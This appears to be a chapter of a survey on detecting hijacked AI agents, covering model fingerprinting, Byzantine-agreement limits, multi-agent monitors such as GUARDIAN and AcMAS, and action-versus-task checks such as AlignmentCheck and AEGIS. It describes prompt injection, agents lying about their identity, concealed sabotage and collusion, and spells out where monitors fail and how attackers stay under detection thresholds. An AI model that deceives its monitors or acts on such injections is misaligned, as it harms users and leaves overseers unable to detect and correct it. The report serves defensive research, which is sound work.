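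The researchers combined network data, such as how each agent set up its encrypted connection, with its clicks, typing and mouse movements on the page. Network data alone couldn't reliably separate the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents. When the classifier also used behaviour on the page, it identified every visit correctly and distinguished the agents from human visitors.

Even with a perfect score on 30 visits, the true error rate for any one agent could be nearly 10%. All the visits used the same test site and instructions. Kang and colleagues didn't test new versions or configurations of the agents, and they expect accuracy to fall as the products change. Their method could help a service notice that a familiar customer has moved to a different agent framework, but the study offers no evidence that anyone would notice if an agent such as Skyvern changed its model and kept its software.

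### Identifying an agent that attacks a system

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) presents Shibboleth, a method that lets a system under attack identify hostile agents. It uses decoy services that appear to hold valuable credentials. Before releasing the credentials, a service asks the agent to name its model, and some services also ask it to explain the work in writing. The defender sees only what reaches the decoy and has no access to the agent's prompt or harness.

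Shibboleth identified the right model out of 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of attacks on the two decoys that collected both the agents' stated model names and their writing. Most of that success came from the stated names, which alone gave 84% to 90% accuracy across three decoys. The agents' writing alone gave 36% to 54%, well above the 7% expected from guessing.

An attacker can tell an agent to lie about which model it is. Six models instructed to give a false name gave the right one in only 8% of runs. Their writing still made it possible to identify the model in 77% of runs, against 81% without the instruction. This experiment used a single attack task and fewer models, so its 77% isn't comparable with the 36% to 54% in the main test. The combined result under deception rose from 8% to 79% when a stated name was trusted only if it belonged to a model already on file, and the writing was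 used otherwise.

Shibboleth's writing test carried over to new harnesses much better than the browser fingerprints did. Its accuracy fell by only three or four percentage points when one harness was left out of the training data, probably because a harness passes on the model's sentences largely unchanged but strongly affects the timing and type of clicks. The defender can add a new model by storing a few recorded attacks by that model, without retraining the classifier.

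The same study identified the harness separately, from how it handled the decoy's responses. Harnesses differ in how long they wait for a slow request, whether they hide passwords from the model, and whether they run several tool calls at once. Shibboleth used such differences to identify the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

The experiment closest to the investor's situation used a decoy that communicated over A2A. An observer who had only the agent's messages, and didn't believe its stated name, could pick the right model out of 15 about half the time. That might justify questioning the research company, but it wouldn't settle a dispute.

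| Method | Who observes the agent | What it identifies | New models | New harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDAR | The company that runs the harness | The model behind a coding agent | Rejects most, but also rejects or misidentifies about a quarter of registered samples | Needs new reference samples for each |
| Browser fingerprints | A website the agent visits | The model behind a browser agent | Weak detection | Accuracy falls to chance without training examples |
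| Web-agent attribution | A website the agent visits | The agent product or framework | Not tested | Not tested |
| Shibboleth | The operator of a decoy under attack | The model and, separately, the harness | Can add one from a few recorded attacks | Writing test loses three or four points |

### Fingerprints in hostile hands

A website can study its visitors without permission and without giving the agent any sign of it. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a hostile site could identify the model and choose a prompt injection known to work against it. The site could show the hostile text only to that model, so an inspector who checked the page with a different model wouldn't see it. It could also serve pages designed to make an expensive model waste tokens at the user's expense. The researchers infer these attacks from their results and didn't carry them out.

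The researchers tested two ways to hide a model: adding random pauses between actions, and instructing every model to browse in the same way. Both made the classifier much less accurate. With four models on the shopping task, the shared instructions cut the classifier's score from 92% to 44%, but retraining it on sessions with those instructions raised the score to 96%. Retraining also largely undid the effect of the pauses. A site that can run the same models under the same conditions can therefore recover the fingerprint.

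Honest operators therefore have competing aims. The research company may want its customers to confirm which model it uses, but the regularities that make this possible also help a hostile website choose its attack. Hiding them could make a genuine agent look like a substitute. LIDAR would avoid part of this conflict because it ignores response times, so adding random pauses alone shouldn't change its result.

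### What a match leaves open

A match is evidence of which model is running, but not proof. Two closely related models may act alike, and a provider could use the right model during an audit and a cheaper one afterwards. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as an update to the harness. Wang and colleagues tested only one version of each harness, so a firm can't assume that its old reference samples still apply after an update.

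Even if the investor's firm were certain which model was running, it wouldn't know whether to trust the briefing. An intruder can edit the research agent's system prompt, or a hostile web page can hijack the agent, without changing the model, so an accurate model test should return a match in both cases.

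## Can a monitor pick out a hijacked agent from the messages in the system?

When several agents work on the same question, a firm can look for a hijacked one by comparing their messages. Suppose the investor's firm asks five research agents whether a company's profits will rise. The agents read each other's answers over several rounds, and the firm acts on their final answer. If an attacker has hijacked one of the five, a monitor that reads all the messages might detect that this agent's arguments differ from the others'. But honest agents also disagree and make mistakes, and several hijacked agents can support each other.

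### Reaching agreement despite traitors

Computer scientists studied a stricter version of this problem long before language models. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send any message to anyone. The loyal generals don't know who the traitors are, and need a method that meets two conditions:

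1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they follow the order that the commander sent.

Without signed messages, a group with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee this. One traitor requires a group of four, and two require seven.

Three generals aren't enough to cope with one traitor. Suppose a commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor and gave the lieutenants different orders, Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages and so must still attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things, which breaks the first condition.

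A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has at least two true versions. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice.

Lamport and colleagues extend the impossibility result to larger groups by contradiction. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it to cope with one traitor by each simulating f of the 3f generals, but the result for three generals shows that this is impossible.

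Signatures remove the limit, because a commander who signs two contradictory orders is exposed as soon as the lieutenants compare them. If agents sign their messages, a firm can likewise catch one that tells different peers different things. But signatures don't expose a hijacked agent that sends everyone the same false answer. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with faulty input devices, such as a radar. Their method ensures that every processor uses the same reading, but the reading may still be meaningless.

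### Why groups of agents don't fit the theorem neatly

Computers that use majority voting to survive faults rely on working processors giving the same output for the same input. But five honest agents given the same input may write five different profit forecasts, all reasonable, and a program can't count those as easily as it counts orders to attack or retreat. Chu adds that the standard methods assume a fixed number of traitors, but instructions that spread between agents can raise that number during a task.

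Agents can struggle to agree even on a trivial question. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on any number that one of them had proposed at the start. With no traitors present, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 15.8%. Just telling the larger model that traitors might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

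Adding one traitor to eight honest agents made agreement much rarer, although four participants are enough to cope with one traitor under the theorem. The traitors mostly stalled the discussion and rarely got the group to settle on an invalid number. Both models were small, and the agents negotiated in text instead of running the generals' algorithm. Ordinary software could count the agents' votes and avoid the stalling, but it would still need answers it can compare.

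*SoK*, the survey of multi-agent security, points out that agreement between agents can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because agents with the same model, prompts or sources tend to behave alike. If all five research agents use one model and read the same false claim on a web page, they may all repeat it, and a majority vote would accept it.

An honest mistake and a deliberate lie may also look the same. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) defines faulty and hostile agents separately, but assumes that the other agents can't tell them apart.

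*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports more encouraging results. In its tests, agents built on language models were more sceptical of wrong messages than traditional agents, and a confidence-weighted vote still worked well when 85.7% of the agents were faulty. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about guaranteed protection against any possible traitor. An outnumbered agent may still recognise the right answer to a test question, but it would find a forecast of next year's profits much harder to check.

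### Turning a conversation into a graph

A monitor can study how claims move between agents instead of counting votes. It represents the conversation as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each agent gets one node per round, so four agents talking for three rounds produce 12 nodes. An edge runs from an agent in one round to each agent that reads its message in the next. The monitor can then follow a claim from the agent that introduced it to those that repeated it.

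A monitor needs access to the messages to pick out a hijacked agent. *SoK* notes that a defence can only judge the interactions it can see. The investor's firm could monitor a discussion that it runs itself, but not one that takes place inside the research company.

Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, use such a graph to find unusual agents without any labelled examples of attacks. After each round, their monitor works as follows:

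1. A small language model turns each agent's answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A neural network combines each vector with those of the agents connected to it and with earlier rounds, then compresses the result.
3. The network tries to reconstruct the original vectors and edges from the compressed version.
4. The monitor scores each agent by how badly the reconstruction fails. The network learns the common patterns best, so an unusual agent usually gets a high score.
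5. The monitor removes the agent with the highest score, and the others continue without it.

Zhou and colleagues tested this mainly with groups of four agents. In one attack, a malicious prompt made a randomly chosen agent argue for a wrong answer. In another, the attacker altered messages between rounds. The table shows how often groups running on GPT-4o gave the right final answer under the first attack. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU), solving competition mathematics problems (MATH) and checking claims against evidence (FEVER).

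| Method | MMLU | MATH | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, no defence | 70.2% | 45.2% | 22.2% |
| DyLAN, a framework for teams of agents with no dedicated defence | 80.1% | 70.3% | 37.3% |
| Challenger, which tells every agent to look for a saboteur | 45.2% | 49.3% | 20.8% |
| Inspector, which adds an agent to check messages | 38.6% | 44.7% | 22.9% |
| GUARDIAN | 81.5% | 72.1% | 39.4% |

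GUARDIAN beat ordinary debate by a wide margin but DyLAN by only one to two points, so most of the improvement doesn't require a monitor of this kind. GUARDIAN's lead over DyLAN on MATH was larger with the older GPT-3.5-turbo, at 8.6 points. Telling agents to suspect each other sharply lowered accuracy on MMLU, much as a warning about traitors made agreement harder in the number game.

The study's detection rate for the first attack, measured on GPT-3.5-turbo, was 72% to 93%. This rate measures how often an agent that GUARDIAN removed was giving bad answers, with early rounds counting more. It doesn't measure how many of the bad agents GUARDIAN caught. Between 8% and 22% of the removed agents were sound, and for altered messages the share was 18% to 31%.

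Even a correct removal doesn't show that an attacker was involved. In one mathematics problem, GUARDIAN first removed the malicious agent and then an honest one that had made an error. The remaining two agreed on the right answer. This is useful if the firm only wants a good answer, but an investigator couldn't tell from the two removals which agent someone had tampered with.

The effect of group size depended on the task. With no attacker present, GUARDIAN's accuracy on MATH fell from 56.2% with four agents to 45.5% with seven, but it barely changed on MMLU and FEVER. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each set of questions, so the results don't show how GUARDIAN would handle an unfamiliar task.

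### Tracing influence back from the final answer

*Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from the group's final answer and works backwards. A separate language model compares each message with what its recipient wrote next. It scores the message 1 if the recipient built on it, −1 if the recipient contradicted it, and 0 if the message had little effect.

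In the last round, an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the group's decision and −1 if it doesn't. For each earlier round, the monitor calculates

Score(i) = (1/k) Σ g(i,j) × Score(j)

Here k is the number of agents that received agent i's message, g(i,j) is the rating of that message to agent j, and Score(j) is agent j's score in the next round. The monitor averages each agent's scores over all rounds. It flags an agent if its average differs from its peers' averages by a mean of at least 1.5.

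For example, suppose that five agents exchange answers once, so there are two rounds. A hijacked agent gives a false forecast, and the other four reject it, agree with each other and decide the final answer. In the last round, the hijacked agent scores −1 and the others score 1. The hijacked agent also scores −1 in the first round, because four agents with a score of 1 rejected its message, and the honest agents again score 1. The hijacked agent therefore differs from every peer by 2, a mean of 2, and the monitor flags it. An honest agent differs by 2 from only one of its four peers, a mean of 0.5.

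But an honest agent that alone found the right answer and failed to persuade the others would get exactly the same scores as the hijacked agent, because the formula measures only how much each agent disagreed with the group.

Collusion also weakens the method. If two of the five agents are hijacked and support each other, each differs by 2 from only three of its four peers, so its mean difference is exactly 1.5. If even one honest agent ignored a hijacked agent's message instead of contradicting it, the hijacked agent's mean would fall below the threshold. If three of the five are hijacked, their answer is the majority, and the monitor flags the two honest agents.

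In their default setup, Wu and colleagues corrupted one agent, which argued convincingly for wrong answers. They tested a flat group of five GPT-4o agents and a hierarchy that added two reviewers. Their main comparison was with G-Safeguard, a graph monitor trained on labelled examples of attacked and honest agents.

On MMLU questions, the attack lowered the flat group's accuracy from 89% to 76%. The new method restored it to 86%, and G-Safeguard restored it to 85%. The methods differed more in detection, where the new method identified the corrupted agent in 91% of cases in the flat group and 93% in the hierarchy, compared with 87% and 89% for G-Safeguard.

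The two monitors differed most when the attacker copied another agent's message and subtly changed its meaning. G-Safeguard's detection rate fell to 83% in the flat group and 81% in the hierarchy, while the new method reached 95% and 94%. G-Safeguard, like GUARDIAN, turns messages into vectors, and two texts that differ in one crucial detail can have very similar vectors.

When the researchers kept changing the attack, the target and the connections between agents, the new method still detected 92% to 94% of attackers, while G-Safeguard detected 83% to 84%. Tracing influence through the whole conversation helped, since the new method's detection rate in a fixed group fell to about 85% without the backward calculation.

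The paper gives no false-alarm rate. With no attacker, adding the monitor changed accuracy by at most two points in fixed groups and raised it by one to three points in changing groups, so any false alarms did little harm to the answers. The extra computation could be a bigger problem, since five agents that all read each other's answers exchange 20 messages per round, and another model must rate each one.

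### Ordinary mistakes

A monitor that looks for anything unusual will find many mistakes by agents that have not been hijacked. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) had agents solve escape-room puzzles made up of small tasks with known answers, so a program could label every action as right or wrong. No attacker took part, but 19.7% of the 17,180 actions in the data used to test detectors were wrong. Even Claude Opus 4.8, the most reliable of the five models tested, got about 11% wrong. If hijacks are rare, such mistakes could easily cause more alarms than hijacks do.

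Ma and colleagues tested 25 detectors, including graph monitors and language models acting as judges. The detectors relied heavily on labelled examples, and their accuracy varied with the model the agents ran on. This is a problem when a firm faces a new kind of attack, for which it has no examples, or switches its agents to a new model.

Errors at the start of a chain were among the hardest to detect. A monitor might therefore blame an agent that repeated a false claim and miss the one that introduced it. Checking only the final result would miss other errors, because 8% to 30% of each model's mistakes occurred in puzzles the agents still solved.

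### Sabotage that looks like cooperation

Hostile agents can also hide among honest ones by staying polite, fluent and in role. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, tested four kinds of concealed sabotage:

- arguing for an answer that is defensible but worse than the best one
- shifting the discussion to a slightly different question
- presenting a false claim as established fact
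- slowing the group down with unnecessary checks and detail

The researchers placed one saboteur in each group of GPT-4o-mini agents, and each group had one of three structures. In a centralised group, a coordinator assigns the work. In a decentralised group, equal agents discuss and vote. In a layered group, higher agents plan and lower ones solve and check.

Decentralised groups had the largest drop in success rate on programming tasks, from 84% to 51% when the saboteur shifted the question and to 55% when it presented false claims as fact. The same attacks lowered the success rate of layered groups from 76% to 62% and 66%, respectively. When a decentralised group grew from three to six agents, its success rate against the shifted question fell from 56% to 31%.

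Delay barely affected accuracy but increased token use, by 68% for a decentralised group on MMLU. A firm would have seen a higher bill, but it would not have found the problem by checking only the answers.

The AgentXposed detector borrows from personality psychology and police interviewing. A language model reads an agent's role and early messages, then scores the agent from 1 to 10 on six traits, including honesty-humility. The detector updates these scores during the conversation. If they move by more than one point on average, it asks the agent a series of indirect questions, each based on the previous reply, and looks for inconsistencies.

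The table shows the detector's power on conversations about MMLU questions.

| Kind of sabotage | Layered | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a worse answer | 78% | 75% | 74% |
| Shifting the question | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| Presenting false claims as fact | 68% | 66% | 68% |
| Delaying the group | 64% | 60% | 56% |

Detection worked slightly better in layered groups, perhaps because clear roles make odd behaviour easier to recognise. But the differences are small, and the unrounded figures are consistent with about 80 cases per entry, so chance could explain several of the differences. Openly hostile agents were much easier to detect, with power as high as 95% in centralised groups.

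Between 75% and 84% of the agents that AgentXposed flagged were real saboteurs. That share would be much lower in a system where sabotage was rare. The trait scores also depend on the agent starting out honest, because if an attacker controls it from its first message, there may be little change to notice.

### Reading a model's internal state

Text monitors fail when a hijacked agent's messages look normal. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead examines *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The paper's detector, AcMAS, takes the activations from the last layer as the model finishes an answer. These form a vector that reflects everything the model has read and written by then.

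The operator first records these vectors while the agents do honest work and averages them into a reference vector, μ. For each new answer with vector h, AcMAS calculates

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

δ is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. In the experiments, AcMAS flagged an agent when δ exceeded 0.12. About 50 honest examples were enough for a good reference.

Whoever runs the detector needs access to the model's internals. The research company could use it on an open model running on its own servers, but not on a closed model it reaches through an API. The investor's firm couldn't use it on the research company's agent in either case.

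Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on five benchmarks with 0% to 40% of the agents compromised. The attackers used plausible but misleading text, altered tool results or false entries in an agent's memory. Agents answered in rounds in the synchronous tests, while in the asynchronous tests each agent started when its task was ready, as agents in real systems often do. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks for AcMAS and two graph monitors, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. BlindGuard, unlike G-Safeguard, learns without labelled attacks.

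| Detector | Power, synchronous | False-alarm rate, synchronous | Power, asynchronous | False-alarm rate, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 94% | 5% | 93% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 80% | 23% | 51% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 61% | 33% | 39% | 55% |

When agents did not exchange messages in rounds, the graph monitors could no longer pick out the compromised ones. G-Safeguard flagged honest agents almost as often as compromised agents, and BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often. Both rely on the regular exchange of messages that their graphs represent. AcMAS assesses each agent separately, so timing hardly affected it.

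The paper summarises these results with the F1 score, which combines power with the share of alarms that are correct. AcMAS scored 0.94 against 0.72 in synchronous tests and 0.93 against 0.38 in asynchronous ones. The 0.38 matches the average of the two graph monitors. G-Safeguard, the better of the two, averaged 0.43, so AcMAS led it by about 0.50 rather than the reported 0.55.

AcMAS also worked with four open models and in groups of 8 to 80 agents. Its F1 score stayed above 0.90 until attackers controlled more than half of the group. The check itself added about 0.2% to the time a model took to answer.

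Detection got worse when the agents moved to a new subject, until the operator added examples of honest agents working on that subject. 50 to 100 examples could be enough. An honest agent given an unusual task might therefore trigger an alarm.

Xu and colleagues also haven't tested an attacker who changes an agent's behaviour slowly to stay under the threshold. In synchronous groups, AcMAS keeps updating its reference with answers it classified as normal. These updates improved detection in the tests, but any attack it misses also enters the reference and could make the next one harder to detect.

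### What happens to a suspected agent

The simplest response to an alarm is to remove the agent or block its messages. How much this disrupts the system depends on whether the other agents can do that agent's work. In GUARDIAN, interchangeable agents answered the same question, so removing one that hadn't been hijacked usually did little harm. Removing only one agent per round limited the damage further.

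Isolating suspects disrupts a group more when its agents are specialists. In one of the AcMAS benchmarks, five agents each handled a different step, such as finding documents, choosing evidence or writing the answer. When G-Safeguard isolated suspects, the share of tasks the group finished fell from 96% to 68%.

Xie and colleagues compared removing the suspect with reminding it of its role and goal over several turns, using the saboteur that argues for worse answers. Removal raised accuracy by about ten points in several of the knowledge and arithmetic tests. On programming tasks, however, removal lowered accuracy in all three structures, while reminders raised accuracy by two to four points. The researchers suggest that programming benefits from more agents, so even a group with a saboteur did better than a smaller group.

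AcMAS tries to correct the agent instead. It moves the suspect's activations towards the reference vector, moving them more if they are further away, and has the model write its answer again. This adds about 12% to the time for that answer. With correction, groups produced a final answer, right or wrong, on 96% to 100% of tasks. Attacks succeeded 2% to 5% of the time, compared with 85% to 91% without a defence. The paper reports that correction also restored accuracy on the three benchmarks where the researchers measured it.

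Even a low false-alarm rate can disrupt a large group. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest agents at each check, and its errors are independent, a group of eight honest agents has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm per check. A firm that removed every suspect would soon lose honest agents. It could instead respond to an alarm by rerunning the work with a fresh agent, or by restricting the suspect's tools while someone investigates.

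Removing the right agent doesn't undo its influence either. Its peers may already have accepted a false claim, saved it in memory or acted on it. If the orchestrator has bought shares because of a false forecast, removing the agent that wrote the forecast won't reverse the trade. *SoK* identifies recovery as one of the main unsolved problems in defending these systems, and notes that prevention only works if the defence acts before the harm becomes irreversible.

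## Can a hijack be detected when an agent's actions depart from its task?

A hijacked agent's messages may look normal while it does something nobody asked for. If an investor requests a news briefing and the agent buys shares, the purchase reveals the hijack. Several detectors therefore record what a task permits or normally involves, then check each tool call and each handoff between agents against that record. They catch most hijacks in tests, but they miss harm done through permitted actions and raise many false alarms when an agent that hasn't been hijacked does something unexpected.

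### Comparing each action with the request

After its session-smuggling tests, Unit 42 proposed a *task anchor*. The client agent records the intent of the user's original request and checks the remote agent's later instructions against it. If the conversation turns to something unrelated, the client flags a possible hijack and ends the session. Unit 42 gives no detection rate for this.

*AgentTracer* (2026) compares the action, target and any constraints of each tool call with the task. A hijacked agent often continues its real work, so legitimate and malicious calls are mixed in the same log and the check has to tell them apart.

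Suppose the investor asks for a briefing on AI market news. The table shows how a check on tools and recipients would treat five actions the orchestrator might take.

| What the orchestrator does | Did the investor ask for it? | Would the check raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the research agent for AI market news | Yes | No |
| Buys 10 shares | No | Yes, because a briefing doesn't require trading |
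| Sends the request to an unapproved agent | No | Yes, because the recipient is wrong |
| Tells the research agent what the investor owns | No | Probably not, because the tool and recipient are the same as in the first row |
| Delivers a briefing that unfairly favours one company | No | No, because delivering a briefing is the task |

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, applies a similar idea to an agent's own actions. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to check whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The monitor's input excludes tool outputs, so instructions planted on a web page can't reach it directly.

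In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested AlignmentCheck on two sets of recorded runs. AgentDojo contains runs of real agents doing office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. AgentDrift contains synthetic runs, including benign ones that are hard to tell from attacks. The last column assumes that 2% of runs are hijacked.

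| Model behind the monitor | Test data | Power | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 4% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |

Power was similar throughout, but the false-alarm rate depended heavily on the model and the data, so a firm can't assume that a published rate will hold for its own agents. The AgentDojo figures may be optimistic, because Meta had already evaluated the monitor on that benchmark, and about 81% of the hijacked runs came from a single GPT-4o version from May 2024.

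### Learning what is normal from past runs

A monitor can also learn from an agent's history. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector designed for agents that repeat the same kind of work. The detector reads the logs of a gateway, a program that the agent's tool calls pass through, so it doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, asks which departments to recommend, and fetches a checklist from each. TraceAegis builds its model of normal behaviour as follows:

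1. It arranges the tools in levels according to their order in past runs. The agent sometimes contacts orthopaedics before psychiatry and sometimes after, so both belong on the same level.
2. It splits each run into *execution units* that follow one branch. A visit to both departments becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.
3. A language model works out the conditions behind each unit, such as knee pain leading to orthopaedics.
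4. The model merges similar cases into a general rule, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

TraceAegis first checks whether a new run's units have appeared before. If they have, a language model checks whether the conditions fit. For example, a run that contacts a department before looking up the symptoms fails the first check, while one that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the second, even if its sequence of tools has appeared before.

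The test data covered this agent and another that handled a company's purchase requests. Each agent had 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs used an unfamiliar sequence of tools, and half used a familiar sequence with the wrong content.

The table shows results for three of the five models tested. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published scores, which are consistent with a test on 300 honest and 300 abnormal runs.

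| Model used by TraceAegis | Agent | Power | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Clinic | 96% | 3% | 0.965 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Purchasing | 93% | 7% | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Clinic | 97% | 8% | 0.948 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Purchasing | 93% | 6% | 0.936 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Clinic | 93% | 36% | 0.814 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Purchasing | 71% | 22% | 0.739 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored lower without the learned rules, at 0.850 for the clinic and 0.842 for purchasing. Removing the step that splits runs into units lowered its score the most, to 0.756. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences in the purchasing test but missed 20 of the 150 familiar sequences that had the wrong content.

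Half of the test runs were abnormal, far more than a firm should expect. If 2% of runs were abnormal, only about 37% of alarms would be correct, even with the best result in the table.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company whose staff attacked one of its own agents, a program that looks for security flaws in code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered action sequences (94%). In one sequence, a planted file made the agent write its report before testing the code. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this exercise.

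*Agent-Sentry* also learns from past runs, but it tracks where the values in each tool call come from. An account number from the user's request is less suspicious than one from an incoming email. A trained classifier examines these sources and the order of the calls. If the result is inconclusive, a second check looks for the value in a list from earlier runs that weren't hijacked, and a language model judges the remaining cases.

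On runs from AgentDojo and a second benchmark, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. It did less well with the GitHub and shopping agents in its designers' larger dataset, because their legitimate work often uses values from outside pages. It would probably have the same problem with a research agent that collects figures from the web.

### Checking steps, links and whole paths

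He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, extend the idea to systems with several agents. Their monitor draws a graph in which the agents and tools are points, and the messages and tool calls are links between them. It checks the graph at three levels:

- **Single steps:** does an agent or tool behave as its role requires?
- **Links:** does a message contain an injection or change the task without authority?
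- **Whole paths:** does a chain of steps match a known attack, even if each step looks harmless?

One case study used an email assistant with separate agents to classify, summarise and answer messages. A hostile email caused the classifier to pass it to the answering agent, which then sent false information. Ordinary automatic replies follow the same path, so the monitor had to check the message's content and recipient to detect the attack.

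The monitor caught the attacks in this study and in another with Magentic-One. He et al. report no detection or false-alarm rates for either study. They considered treating every unpredicted path as an attack but expected too many false alarms. Instead, a language model proposes a list of dangerous paths, and security experts revise it. If a path matches the list but each step and link looks normal, a person decides.

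TraceAegis can therefore flag a sequence simply because it is new, while SentinelAgent's path check depends on someone having anticipated the attack.

### Limits for a single job

AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need*, sets limits for each job on a computing cluster instead of learning from past jobs. The limits cover files, data volumes, network addresses, tools and running time. A user can write them, start from a template, or have a language model infer them from the job description. AEGIS then signs the limits and ties them to the job's ID so an attacker can't substitute looser ones.

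In AEGIS, a monitor in the operating system's kernel, rather than the agent itself, records the agent's actions. Programs need the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Every second, the monitor signs a list of what the agent did and sends it to a separate verifier, which compares it with the agent's limits. This differs from hardware attestation, which signs a record of the software a machine loaded.

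AEGIS slows the agent down for minor violations and cuts off access to shared files for moderate ones. It suspends the job for severe violations, and for critical ones it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

The researchers tested four kinds of hijack, three times each. The first planted instructions in shared research files, and the second planted them in a temporary folder that several users' jobs could read. The third used a compromised tool. In the fourth, one hijacked agent left data in a shared location for another to send out.

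AEGIS detected every attack, with a median delay of about half a second. The attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting period, so a longer period would have increased the delay. By the time of detection, the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, which is little data but enough for a password.

In a simulated comparison, a monitor that examined each agent separately missed all four attacks. AEGIS caught the cooperating agents because its verifier raises an alarm when one agent writes to a location and another soon reads from it. Honest teams also share files, so the limits must specify which agents may share them.

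None of the six harmless workflows raised an alarm, including one in which two agents had permission to work together. But the six workflows contained only 42 actions in total, so the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 7% per action. The perfect detection rate is also weak evidence about new attacks, because each of the four simulated attacks had a specialised check suited to it. When the researchers switched off any one of the four checks, exactly one attack got through.

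For the news briefing, AEGIS could forbid connections to the trading service. But it detects violations after they begin, and half a second may be long enough to complete a purchase. A rule that the orchestrator's software applies before each tool call would stop the trade.

### When every action is permitted

A hijacked agent can do harm without breaking any rule about its tools. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a series of actions can break a rule even when each action is permitted and no attacker is involved. For example, the orchestrator may have permission to read the investor's portfolio and to send questions to the research agent. If it copies the portfolio into a question, it leaks the portfolio using only permitted actions.

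A rule covering the whole sequence of actions could prevent this leak by blocking outside messages once the agent has read private data. But the orchestrator might legitimately need to ask for news about companies the investor owns. To allow that question and still block the leak, the check has to judge what the message reveals, which is much harder than judging whether a briefing needs a trading tool.

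*Agent-Sentry* excludes attacks that change only an agent's text, such as a false summary, because there is no action to block. The investor's firm would have to compare a biased briefing with other sources to catch it. Agent-Sentry also can't reliably stop a payment based on a convincing fake invoice. If the user asked the agent to pay the bill, the payment fits the task, and only the account number is wrong.

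### Unfamiliar tools and changes of plan

Learned baselines can fail when an agent's work changes. Abbasi and colleagues tested several simple detectors trained on past runs, along with their own version of a published design. They didn't test TraceAegis or SentinelAgent directly, but their results show problems that any learned baseline might have.

One detector used tool names and general habits, such as how many different tools the agent called. It scored a random hijacked run higher than a random honest one about 88% of the time, but if 2% of runs were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one. It flagged 12% of ordinary honest runs and 39% of the honest runs that were hard to tell from attacks. When the researchers hid all the tool names, as if each tool were new, its overall false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%.

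None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, although detectors of the same types trained on AgentDojo did much better there. Some had learned how the test data was made instead of how a hijacked agent behaves. In AgentDrift, for example, attacked runs tended to have shorter tool outputs. When the researchers lengthened the hostile text, the power of the detector described above fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have worked on an agent.

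AlignmentCheck separated hijacked from honest runs fairly well on both benchmarks without training on either. Checking whether an action serves the request may therefore generalize better to new tools than checking whether the agent has taken it before, although the evidence comes from one monitor and two benchmarks.

Honest agents also have to change their plans. If the research agent's usual news site is down, it may try another site or pay for an article. A defence called CaMeL sets the expected steps in advance, based on the user's request. *Agent-Sentry* reports that, as a result, CaMeL could not complete any of the open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether defences leave agents usable.

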